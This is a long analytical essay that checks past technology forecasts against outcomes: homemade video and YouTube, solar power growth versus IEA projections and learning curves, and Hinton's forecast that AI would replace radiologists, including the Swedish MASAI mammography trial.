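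Makers also needed a way to find an audience. YouTube offered search, suggested related videos and let people embed clips in other websites. Reviews by film bloggers, which the film database IMDb lists, helped independent feature films. *Cinematic Explosion* (Waldfogel, 2015) examined films ranked between about 800th and 1,000th in popularity each year. None of those from the early 1990s had a review by a critic, but about 60% of those released since 2005 did.

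The last complement was a way for creators to be paid. YouTube began sharing advertising revenue with a few chosen creators in May 2007 and opened the scheme to applicants that December. Creators usually get 55% of the advertising revenue from an ordinary video.

Making a living from homemade video required all of these, so it became possible only when the last one arrived. A forecaster who predicted the camera and the software correctly but ignored everything else would have named about 2000, seven years too early. In 2002 an Adobe manager was still comparing video editing to desktop publishing, and told TV Technology that "All we are waiting for is processing power".

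Forecasters could extrapolate disk prices or the spread of broadband, but those trends didn't show that a company would store strangers' videos at its own expense and then pay the strangers. Kapor came closest to predicting this, because he wrote mainly about the network and who would be allowed to use it. The open internet gave small producers the access he wanted, but most of them now depend on a single company that sets the terms and can change them.

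### Who makes what in 2026

YouTube took 15.8% of the time Americans spent watching television in August 2026, more than twice Netflix's 7.7%, according to figures from Nielsen, the audience measurement company (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*). This excludes viewing on phones and computers. The share was a record, up from 14.2% in July. It rose partly because total viewing fell by 4.4% after the football World Cup, but time spent on YouTube also rose by 6%, and by 9% among people aged 50 and over.

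Nielsen is about to change its method, so its next figures may not be comparable. YouTube's share also includes music videos, news and clips from professional broadcasters, so amateurs and former amateurs account for only part of it. Traditional television is shrinking, but broadcast and cable together still had 36.4% of viewing in August, so the certain death that Gilder's publisher advertised has not happened.

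Counts of how many films people now make vary widely by source. According to S&P Global (2026), the major American studios released 97 films in cinemas in 2025, including 19 re-releases. They averaged 112 a year from 2011 to 2019. S&P Global expects the 2025 films to bring in about $22 billion in total, a quarter less than the 2019 films.

Film output outside the studios has grown a great deal. The economist Waldfogel counted the American features and documentaries listed on IMDb: a few hundred for 1980, about 2,000 a year just before 2000 and nearly 7,000 for 2012. Some of that growth probably reflects better record-keeping, since IMDb depends on people submitting their films. In *How many feature films never sign with a sales agent*, Follows counted 224,914 fiction features made worldwide from 2000 to 2024, or about 9,000 a year.

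*Lights, Camera, Records*, a report from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses a stricter database than IMDb. India made 2,605 films in 2024, over a quarter of the world total, and Japan came second with 685. The United States therefore made fewer than 685, less than a tenth of its IMDb figure for 2012. Most of the difference is films that few people see.

Employment in the American film industry grew as video became cheap, at least while its complements were becoming available. Census figures in Waldfogel (2022), *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, show that film and video companies, including cinemas, employed 271,000 people in 2002 and 317,000 in 2017. Revenue grew by only 3% after inflation. Another 83,000 people ran one-person film and video businesses in 2016. Across the creative occupations, total earnings rose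 while earnings per worker fell, perhaps partly because more people were doing such work part-time.

Many film and television workers have lost their jobs since 2022, especially around Los Angeles. Streaming companies cut their spending, writers and actors went on strike in 2023, and producers moved work abroad. YouTube's growth may have contributed by drawing viewers and advertisers away, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other causes.

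### Early, or wrong

Gilder's admirers can say that he was right but about a decade early. As he predicted, people without a studio now make and distribute their own films at a tiny fraction of the old cost, to scattered audiences with special interests. Ed Burns made the feature *Newlyweds* (2011) for $9,000 with a Canon stills camera. By late 2013, Amazon was selling 1,230 of the roughly 6,000 American films made in 2010, more than twice the 534 that had reached cinemas.

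The size of Gilder's timing error depends on how one reads his sentence about screenwriters. He wrote that they "will be able to" make and distribute films, which is a forecast of capability. If they gained that ability in 2007, when the last complement arrived, he was three years late on a ten-year horizon, just inside the 30% margin. If the forecast required thousands of screenwriters to do so each year, it came true some time after 2010, and he was at least six years late.

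The forecast's starting date is also uncertain. Educom's *Talking with George Gilder* (1994) notes that the book first came out in 1990 and that the 1994 edition had five new chapters. If the first edition already contained the forecast, the deadline was 2000, and the forecast was seven years late even on the generous reading.

Gilder's critics can say that the date hardly matters because he predicted the wrong change. He expected the film business to become something like the book business. Instead, the studios kept control of expensive feature films, and amateurs created a different medium of tutorials, video diaries, jokes and recordings of people playing games. Few of the successful amateurs had been screenwriters trying to break into Hollywood. YouTube capped most uploads at ten minutes from 2006 until 2010, which was too short for a feature film.

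Forecasters could have seen in 1994 why the comparison with desktop publishing would fail. One person can write a book, so cheap layout and printing removed most of the remaining cost. A film also needs actors, a crew, sets and places to shoot. Waldfogel puts the price of a professional film camera before 2000 at about $250,000 and the studios' average production budget at about $100 million, so even a studio that bought its camera would have saved only about 0.25% if the camera had been free. Sellers of AI video generators now make the same argument from falling costs, although their product could also remove the need for a crew and sets.

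The popularity of films also seems easier to predict than that of books. In Waldfogel (2022), facts known before release, such as genre and, for films, budget, explained 57% of the variation in popularity among films but only 21% among books. The comparison is rough because the book data covered only bestsellers. Cheap tools help outsiders most when nobody can tell in advance what will succeed. More than a tenth of the titles on *USA Today*'s weekly bestseller lists in 2012 had started as self-published books. Waldfogel estimates that films that would not have existed without digital technology earned a similar share of film revenue in 2016, about 10%. But studios could still reliably draw audiences by spending a lot of money, often on a sequel.

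The strongest evidence against the critics is the independent share of American box-office revenue, which was about 20% until 2005 and passed 40% in 2012. But Waldfogel counted a film as independent if none of eight major studios had helped produce it, which can include expensive films from well-funded companies. A better example is the horror film *Iron Lung*, which Mark Fischbach, famous on YouTube as Markiplier, released in cinemas without a studio in January 2026. He wrote, directed and paid for it, and it earned several times its budget. This is very close to what Gilder described, but it came 22 years after his deadline, and Fischbach had first spent more than a decade building an audience on YouTube.

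On balance, the critics are right about feature films, and the admirers are right about distribution costs and the demand for specialised video.

| Forecast | Due | Direction | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future Stuff*, 1989: video rental shops out of business | 2000 | Right | At least 10 years late, since Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010 | Roughly right, though discs by post came before streaming |
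| Kapor, 1991: a network in nearly all American homes | 2010 | Right | About 10 years late | Right |
| Kapor, 1991: video on demand opens to independent work | None given | Right | Happened from 2005 | Right, except for the blank tapes |
| Gilder, 1994: thousands of screenwriters able to make and distribute films | 2004 | Right | About 3 years late | Partly right |
| Gilder, 1994: the film business comes to resemble book publishing | 2004, if the same decade applies | Right for the number of films | Has not happened for revenue | Wrong for features |
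| Warnock, 1994: video follows print design | None given | Right | He said only that it would be slow | Right for the tools |

Every forecaster correctly predicted the direction of change, but the two who best predicted its form gave no date for the change in video itself. Kapor also declined to say what most people would do with the network, because "the users of the network will surprise us". He gave the example of the spreadsheet, which Apple's founders had not imagined when they designed the Apple II, but which became a main reason to buy one.

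## Solar power

Forecasters of desktop video tended to name dates that were too early. Official forecasters expected the world to build far less solar power than it did, and people who extended the trend came closer.

Solar panels contain photovoltaic (PV) cells, which turn sunlight directly into electricity. The industry measures solar capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of output in full sun. Because of nights and clouds, a panel's average output over a year is about an eighth of its full-sun output.

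### The International Energy Agency's record

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios that run decades ahead in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Even the most progressive scenarios in the editions since 1993 fell far short of solar's actual growth, according to an examination reported in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

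The main scenario in the 2010 edition of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected about 180 GW of solar panels by 2024. The world reached that level in early 2015, nine years earlier than projected. The 2018 edition projected that yearly additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added seven times that much in 2025.

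The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made the pattern famous with a chart he updated every year. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey explains that each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay nearly level.

The IEA replies that the *Outlook* scenarios are not forecasts. Koomey explains that the main scenario of that period assumed governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. Governments instead adopted stronger policies.

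That defence does not cover the IEA's shorter-range market reports, which the IEA calls forecasts. In 2021 it expected yearly solar additions to pass 160 GW by 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. The world added about 220 GW in 2022. The IEA's 2022 forecast for all renewable power was 76% higher than its 2020 forecast, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*.

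| IEA publication | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook* 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | About 2,200 GW |
| *World Energy Outlook* 2018 | Additions shrinking to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 634 GW added in 2025 |
| Market update, 2021 | Additions above 160 GW a year by 2022 | About 220 GW |
| *Renewables 2025* | Nearly 600 GW in 2025, then slightly less each year to 2028 | 634 GW in 2025; 547 GW expected for 2026 |
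| *World Energy Outlook* 2025 | 540–650 GW a year to 2035 | Not yet due |
| *Renewables 2026* | 632 GW in 2030 | Not yet due |

Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual additions to level off at 120–125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Additions in 2024 were about 540 GW. BloombergNEF, a research firm, admitted that its forecasts had almost always been close to the outcome or well below it.

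Nobody knows exactly how much solar capacity the world builds. For 2025, the IEA first counted 605 GW and later 634 GW, while the trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW. Some countries report the output of the panels, and others report the smaller output of the equipment that converts the panels' current for the grid. The counts differ by about a tenth, which is far too little to explain the errors in the old forecasts.

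Forecasts that annual solar additions would stay level have finally turned out to be roughly right. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects additions to fall by 14% in 2026, the first drop in more than a decade. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it expected as recently as August.

### The learning curve

People who expected solar to grow faster mostly relied on a regularity that the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936. Each time the total number of aeroplanes ever built doubled, the cost of building one fell by about the same percentage. This is Wright's law, also called the learning curve or experience curve:

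cost = *a* × *Q*^(−*b*)

Here *Q* is cumulative output, or everything the industry has ever made, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how fast the cost falls as output grows. If *Q* doubles, the new cost is *a* × (2*Q*)^(−*b*), which is 2^(−*b*) times the old cost, so each doubling cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*). For a cut of 20%, 2^(−*b*) must be 0.8, which makes *b* about 0.32.

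Suppose panels cost $1.00 a watt when the industry has made 100 GW, and the price falls 20% each time total production doubles. Panels will then cost 80 cents a watt at 200 GW, 64 cents at 400 GW, 51 cents at 800 GW and, after five doublings, 33 cents at 3,200 GW.

The formula contains no dates, so to get one a forecaster has to assume a growth rate for output. If cumulative output grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years and costs fall by 7% a year. If it grows by 10% a year, it takes more than seven years to double and costs fall by only 3% a year.

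Koomey reports that the cost of panels has historically fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of total installed capacity. He used this to show that the IEA's projection of constant annual installations was inconsistent. The world had about 500 GW of panels at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for another 20 years would have brought the total to 2,500 GW, more than two doublings, and made panels about 40% cheaper. The projection therefore implied that a large price cut would not increase annual sales.

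Whole solar plants have become cheaper even faster. The cost of building a large one fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026). By the agency's count, capacity grew from about 40 GW to 2,393 GW over that period. That is nearly six doublings, with the cost falling by about 30% per doubling on average.

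By the same arithmetic, progress should slow from now on, because a bigger industry takes longer to double its cumulative output. The IEA expects the world to add 3,600 GW from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is only about 1.2 doublings from the 2,800 GW in place at the end of 2025. Costs would fall by 23% over the six years at 20% per doubling, or by 35% at the faster rate since 2010.

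### A date with an error bar

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far actual costs tend to stray from a learning curve drawn through past prices. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals, milk and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved.

Their model predicts cost from time instead of cumulative output. It uses the logarithm of the cost, so equal steps mean equal percentage changes. Each year the logarithm moves by an average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks persist, so a bad year leaves the cost higher in every later year than it would otherwise have been.

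To test the model, they forecast up to 20 years ahead from each past date, estimating the drift from only the previous five yearly changes. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

Two things make such a forecast miss. Suppose a typical yearly shock has variance σ². Over a horizon of τ years the forecaster meets τ new shocks, which add up to a variance of σ²τ. The forecaster also has only an estimate of the drift. If it comes from *m* past changes, its variance is σ²/*m*, and the mistake repeats every year for τ years, which contributes σ²τ²/*m*. The variance of the forecast error is therefore about

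σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

With five years of data, the bracket is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. With 33 years of data, the 20-year figure drops to about 32. A long record therefore helps distant forecasts most, because errors in the estimated drift affect them most.

Forecast errors for the 53 technologies grew with the horizon in this way, but their variance was about twice what the simple formula gives. Farmer and Lafond added a correction because shocks tend to come in runs, with one disappointing year following another. Beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

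"How predictable is technological progress?" used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels. The price fell by about 10% a year on average, and each year's change typically differed from that average by about 15 percentage points. The paper forecast that panels would probably keep getting cheaper at the same rate, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt.

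The formula turns "it keeps getting better" into probabilities that a planner can use. Suppose solar panels become competitive for some purpose once they cost a third of their 2013 price. If prices follow the average trend, that happens in 2024. With the corrected formula, the chance that panels are that cheap is about 10% in 2018, 50% in 2024 and nearly 80% in 2033. Even with a good 33-year record, the range of likely dates is wide, and it extends further after 2024 than before it.

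Prices since then have been at the low end of the forecast range. The middle forecast for 2024 was about $0.27 a watt, with a 95% range of about $0.06 to $1.28, and Chinese factories were selling panels for around $0.10 by the end of that year. Manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss, so some of the drop may not last.

Farmer and Lafond left 13 technologies out of their test because they had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at an early date could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the test understates the real uncertainty.

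They also extended the growth trend in solar energy production, which worked much less well. Solar supplied about 0.2% of the world's energy in 2013 and had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades. At that rate, it would supply 20% by 2027. Counted the same way, its share in 2025 was about 4%, compared with 11% on the trend. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend.

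They compared this with an IEA scenario with unusually high use of renewables, in which solar supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar already met about 9% of demand in 2025, according to PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*. At the present pace of building, it would pass 16% in the early 2030s, nearly 20 years ahead of the scenario, though its growth has been slower than the trend predicted.

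### What a fast transition would cost

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares cost forecasts based on time with those based on cumulative output. Both usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. When an industry's output grows at a steady rate, the two methods give almost the same forecasts, so it is hard to tell from past prices whether production itself makes a technology cheaper.

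If solar panel costs fall with time alone, a government deciding whether to subsidise production can wait for cheap panels, but if costs fall with output, buying early makes later panels cheaper for everyone.

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied Wright's law, with error bars, to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They first checked the models that inform international climate policy. Across 2,905 scenarios, the projected fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which made systems 80% cheaper over the decade, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

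The models overestimated solar's future cost partly because modellers had set floors on how far its price could fall. Real prices repeatedly fell below those floors. A 2010 forecast that used Wright's law without floors came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models.

Way and colleagues then simulated the cost of running the world's energy system until 2070 in three futures, in which fossil fuels disappear by about 2050, disappear by about 2070, or stay dominant. Phasing them out by 2050 had roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper than keeping them dominant, before counting damage from climate change. The expected saving was about $12 trillion if future costs are discounted at 1.4% a year, and about $5 trillion at 5%.

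This is a forecast of cost, with no adoption date. The researchers chose how fast each technology would spread and calculated what that would cost. Their fast scenario requires solar to keep growing for about a decade at slightly below its long-run rate. Capacity tripled in the four years to the start of 2026, growing about 32% a year, but the IEA's figure for 2026 implies growth of about 20%.

Critics of cost extrapolation also doubt that prices can keep falling. In *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that "there could be floors these prices smash into on their way down". Panels rose in price in early 2021 because of a shortage of polysilicon, which most solar cells are made from. The shortage passed and prices fell to new lows, but there must be a floor somewhere, since glass, metal and labour cost money. Gambhir also thought that experts' forecasts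 had been too cautious, because anyone who predicted an 80% fall in ten years risked ridicule.

Another objection is that Wright's law is a correlation, so faster production might not cut costs as much as the model assumes. Way and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that costs fall with time alone and reached similar conclusions. Their treatment of the grid is harder to defend. They lacked detailed data on power line costs, so they assumed that the cost per unit would stay at today's level, but much of the trouble now involves power lines.

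### Why buyers followed the price

Solar had an unusually simple threshold for adoption. A unit of electricity from a panel is as useful to a power company as one from a coal plant, so a forecaster could measure both solar's progress and the level it had to reach as cost per unit of energy.

Solar power also had existing buyers. Power companies already had customers and wires, and they tended to buy from the cheapest supplier. Households with panels used the same lamps and sockets as before. Panels are a standard product, so when manufacturers in China learn to make them more cheaply, the price of a rooftop system in Pakistan falls too. Pakistan added around 10 GW of solar in 2025, nearly all of it in small systems on and off the grid, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

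Subsidies supported demand while solar was still expensive. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and other countries copied the policy. Electricity customers in these countries paid for the costly early doublings of cumulative production. Without this support, the learning curve would have had the same shape, but the industry might have taken decades longer to move along it.

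Enthusiasts for the trend underestimate how much policy still matters. China installed over 60% of the world's new solar in 2025. In June that year it replaced fixed prices for new plants with auctions, and developers rushed to finish before the change. Chinese additions in April 2026 were 79% lower than a year earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *Why China's solar boom is slowing down*. BloombergNEF expects additions to fall 37% over the whole year. The IEA was wrong about how fast solar would grow but had a point in treating government policy as a main driver.

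Solar has so far mostly met new demand. It accounted for 27% of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025, the largest share of any source, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). But a source can lead growth for years before it replaces much of the output of older power plants.

### Midday and the grid

Solar panels in the same region produce the most power at about the same time. As more are installed, they lower the midday price of electricity, and on sunny days grid operators order some to switch off, which is called curtailment.

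As more solar farms are built, their cost falls, but the cost at which a new one is worth building can fall too. Suppose a solar farm can produce 1,000 megawatt-hours a year and sells them at $50 each, for $50,000. Developers then build more solar farms nearby, the midday price drops to $30, and the operator curtails a tenth of the output. The farm now earns $27,000, or 46% less. For a new farm to be as good an investment as the first, it would have to cost 46% less to build and run. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, that takes nearly three doublings.

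Solar probably exceeds 20% of electricity demand in more than ten countries this year, according to de l'Epine (2026), who leads market analysis for an international solar research programme. She describes curtailment as a problem that lasts until countries adopt remedies they are already trying, such as storage, stronger grids, links to neighbouring countries, and new uses for surplus power in heating or transport.

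Batteries can move midday electricity to the evening, and their costs have also fallen by about 10% a year, so the trend may remove this obstacle as well. Power lines don't follow a learning curve in the same way. Developers need permits, land and the consent of people who live along the route, and a finished solar farm can't earn anything until it is connected. In 2024 the IEA counted about 1,650 GW of advanced-stage renewable projects waiting for a grid connection, nearly three times the solar capacity added worldwide the next year.

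The IEA now expects additions of 632 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025, and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. Both forecasts are again nearly flat. The IEA had no good reason to forecast flat additions in 2018, but forecasters today can point to lower midday prices, crowded grids and the end of China's fixed tariff. If these forecasts are too low again, the most likely reason is cheaper batteries.

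## Radiology

Power companies could buy solar electricity as soon as it was cheap enough, but a hospital can't buy diagnoses from a computer as easily, because a doctor usually has to take responsibility for them. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, mammograms, and CT and MRI scans. Ten years ago, one of the world's best-known AI researchers forecast that software would soon do this better than they could.

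Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, a way of training neural networks with many layers. At a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could do, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans patients need, and he knew much less about those.

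*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, an online essay, treats Hinton's forecast as an offhand remark, and Hinton now describes it as just a lecture at a hospital. But he also made the forecast on a conference stage and repeated it to a journalist, whose interview a reader quoted on the forum of AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. It is fair to hold him to the forecast, and the ten years he gave ended this autumn.

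### What the software can do

Image-reading software was rare in 2016. By the end of that year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised the sale of 61 devices that used AI, across all of medicine, according to yearly counts in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

CheXNet, a model that Stanford researchers released in 2017 after training it on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But the test X-rays came from the same hospital as the training images. Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at a different hospital, according to Slashdot's summary of that article, also titled *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*.

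Hospitals use different scanners and treat different patients, and a neural network will use any pattern that predicts the answer in its training images, even one unrelated to disease. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in X-rays from two American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about one in a hundred from the other. A network could tell which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia network could therefore score well partly by recognising the hospital system, and it was less accurate on X-rays from a third system.

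AI has gone furthest in breast screening. In 2023, researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm reported that AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists reading the same mammograms, according to AuntMinnie. If Hinton meant single, well-studied tasks, his prediction came true within the five to ten years he gave.

Products that cover a whole image are only now arriving. In September 2026 the FDA cleared software from DeepHealth that finds and marks suspected abnormalities anywhere in a chest X-ray (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Aidoc has software that drafts the text of a chest X-ray report. The FDA has given it breakthrough device designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not allow Aidoc to sell it (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*,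 2026).

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on what AI does for patients and radiologists comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg to double reading or to AI-supported screening.

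In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

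| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

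Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and they did not raise significantly more false alarms.

The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse than standard screening if its interval cancer rate was less than 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly passes the test, but it doesn't establish that AI cut interval cancers, which is what AusDoc's headline said.

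Including interval cancers, about 420 cancers were found in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, although random assignment should have made the groups about equally likely to have cancer. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never. Early detection helps women whose cancer would have been found later, but it leads to unnecessary treatment if the cancer would never have been found. Of the 76 extra cancers that screening found, 53 were invasive and 23 had not spread beyond where they began. Only longer follow-up can show how many of them would have caused harm, and the published results do not cover deaths.

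The trial saved little labour in absolute terms. If a radiologist reads 50 screening mammograms an hour, 48,444 fewer readings save about 970 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's work. American hospitals would save even less, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there.

### Products, users and radiologists

The FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, including 1,230 for radiology, according to Mesko. The agency authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. But authorisation "is not adoption", Lee and Youn (2026) write in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. It also does not establish that a device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals and found studies of only three devices' effects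 on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

About half of American radiologists now use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. In Britain, 75% of radiology departments use it, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. The British figure is higher partly because it counts a whole department as using AI if anyone there uses a single tool. Only 24% of departments said that drafting reports with AI, the most helpful application, had reduced their workload.

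Meanwhile, the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Mousa gives a lower figure of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over those years, so real pay rose by about 9%. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, has increased its number of radiologists by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business).

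Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand than the number of radiologists, because training places limit how many people can enter the profession. If hospitals wanted fewer radiologists, pay would fall and vacancies would disappear well before the headcount shrank, but neither has happened.

Some students had to weigh Hinton's advice, including a trainee radiologist who was in college when Hinton gave it and later wrote an essay for The New Republic. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, they would now be short another five classes of radiologists, or over 5,000 people.

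### Rules, payment and plumbing

Institutional friction explains part of the gap between the software's results and the job market, but some kinds of friction could have delayed adoption more than others.

Most radiology products detect one condition in one type of image, and a company that retrains a model has generally had to get a new FDA clearance. Over 96% of AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This favours small additions to existing products. Since 2024 the FDA has offered companies a way to get planned changes approved in advance, which should reduce the need for new clearances.

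A radiologist would need dozens of single-finding programs to cover a day's work, and their false alarms add up. Suppose a hospital runs 20 programs on a healthy patient's scan and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the radiologist has to check every one. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down for this reason. Developers built narrow products partly because of regulation and partly because they had enough labelled images for only some conditions.

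Liability is harder to fix with better rules. According to *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, radiologists are among the doctors sued most often, and some insurers refuse to cover any harm that AI causes. Gans explains that insurers worry because a radiologist's mistake harms one patient, but a software fault can harm many in the same way. They would have that worry under any law, and a long safety record would do more to remove it than a new statute.

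American insurers mostly pay for a doctor's work interpreting a scan, so a hospital that buys software usually can't charge more for using it. Of the ten radiology products checked for the essay, only one had a billing code, and hospitals could use that code only together with human work. Coverage is changing one product at a time. AuntMinnie's *Image Processing* page lists a decision to cover Cleerly's software for analysing heart scans from October 2025, and a January 2026 proposal by NGS, a company that processes claims for the public insurer Medicare, not to cover AI analysis of brain MRI. Black Book Research's *Black Book RSNA Flash Poll* surveyed 212 hospital and radiology leaders, and only 24% of the organisations using imaging AI reported a clear, measured financial return.

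The requirement for a doctor's signature is the only rule that directly prevents AI from replacing radiologists. Patients could not legally use any of the ten products without a doctor, and American federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said this year that AI could replace a great many radiologists at once. Other hospital leaders have also suggested that only regulation prevents this.

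Finally, hospitals have to install the software. It must collect images from the hospital's archive, finish before the radiologist opens the scan and put its findings into the radiologist's report. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 502 of the 740 companies with FDA-authorised AI devices in any specialty have only one, so a hospital that wants broad coverage has to deal with many suppliers. The hospital must then keep checking that each program still works on its own patients and scanners. The American College of Radiology (2026) approved its first practice standard for imaging AI only this year, and British departments say they lack the staff and expertise for this work.

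### A task and a job

Two other factors would have protected radiologists even without these obstacles. The first is that they spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervise scans, choose how to carry them out, explain results to other doctors and teach. New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) quotes a New York Times article in which David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, makes the general point that predictions of AI taking jobs often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do".

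In a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said he was misled because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

The other cause is demand. Hinton now says that health care is "elastic", meaning that doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. The increase in scans needed to protect radiologists' jobs depends on how much of their work the software does. Reading scans takes 36% of a radiologist's time, so if software halved reading time, hospitals could handle the same number of scans with 18% fewer radiologists. Scans would have to increase by 22% to keep all the current radiologists busy. If software did all the reading, scans would have to increase by 56%.

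Elastic demand explains little of the last decade's growth in scans, though it may plausibly explain the next decade's. AI has not yet much reduced the work of reading scans, since most British departments that use it report no relief and some software adds work. The growth that has kept radiologists busy must have come mainly from other causes, such as ageing populations and doctors' increasing reliance on CT. Elastic demand does have an older precedent in the switch from film to digital images around 2000, when radiologists could read each scan faster and hospitals responded by doing many more scans.

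A shortage of technologists, who position patients and run the machines, can also limit the number of scans. The San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 technologists, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). If hospitals can't fill those jobs, making scans cheaper to read will not produce more of them, and some radiologists could have less to do after all.

### Was Hinton only early?

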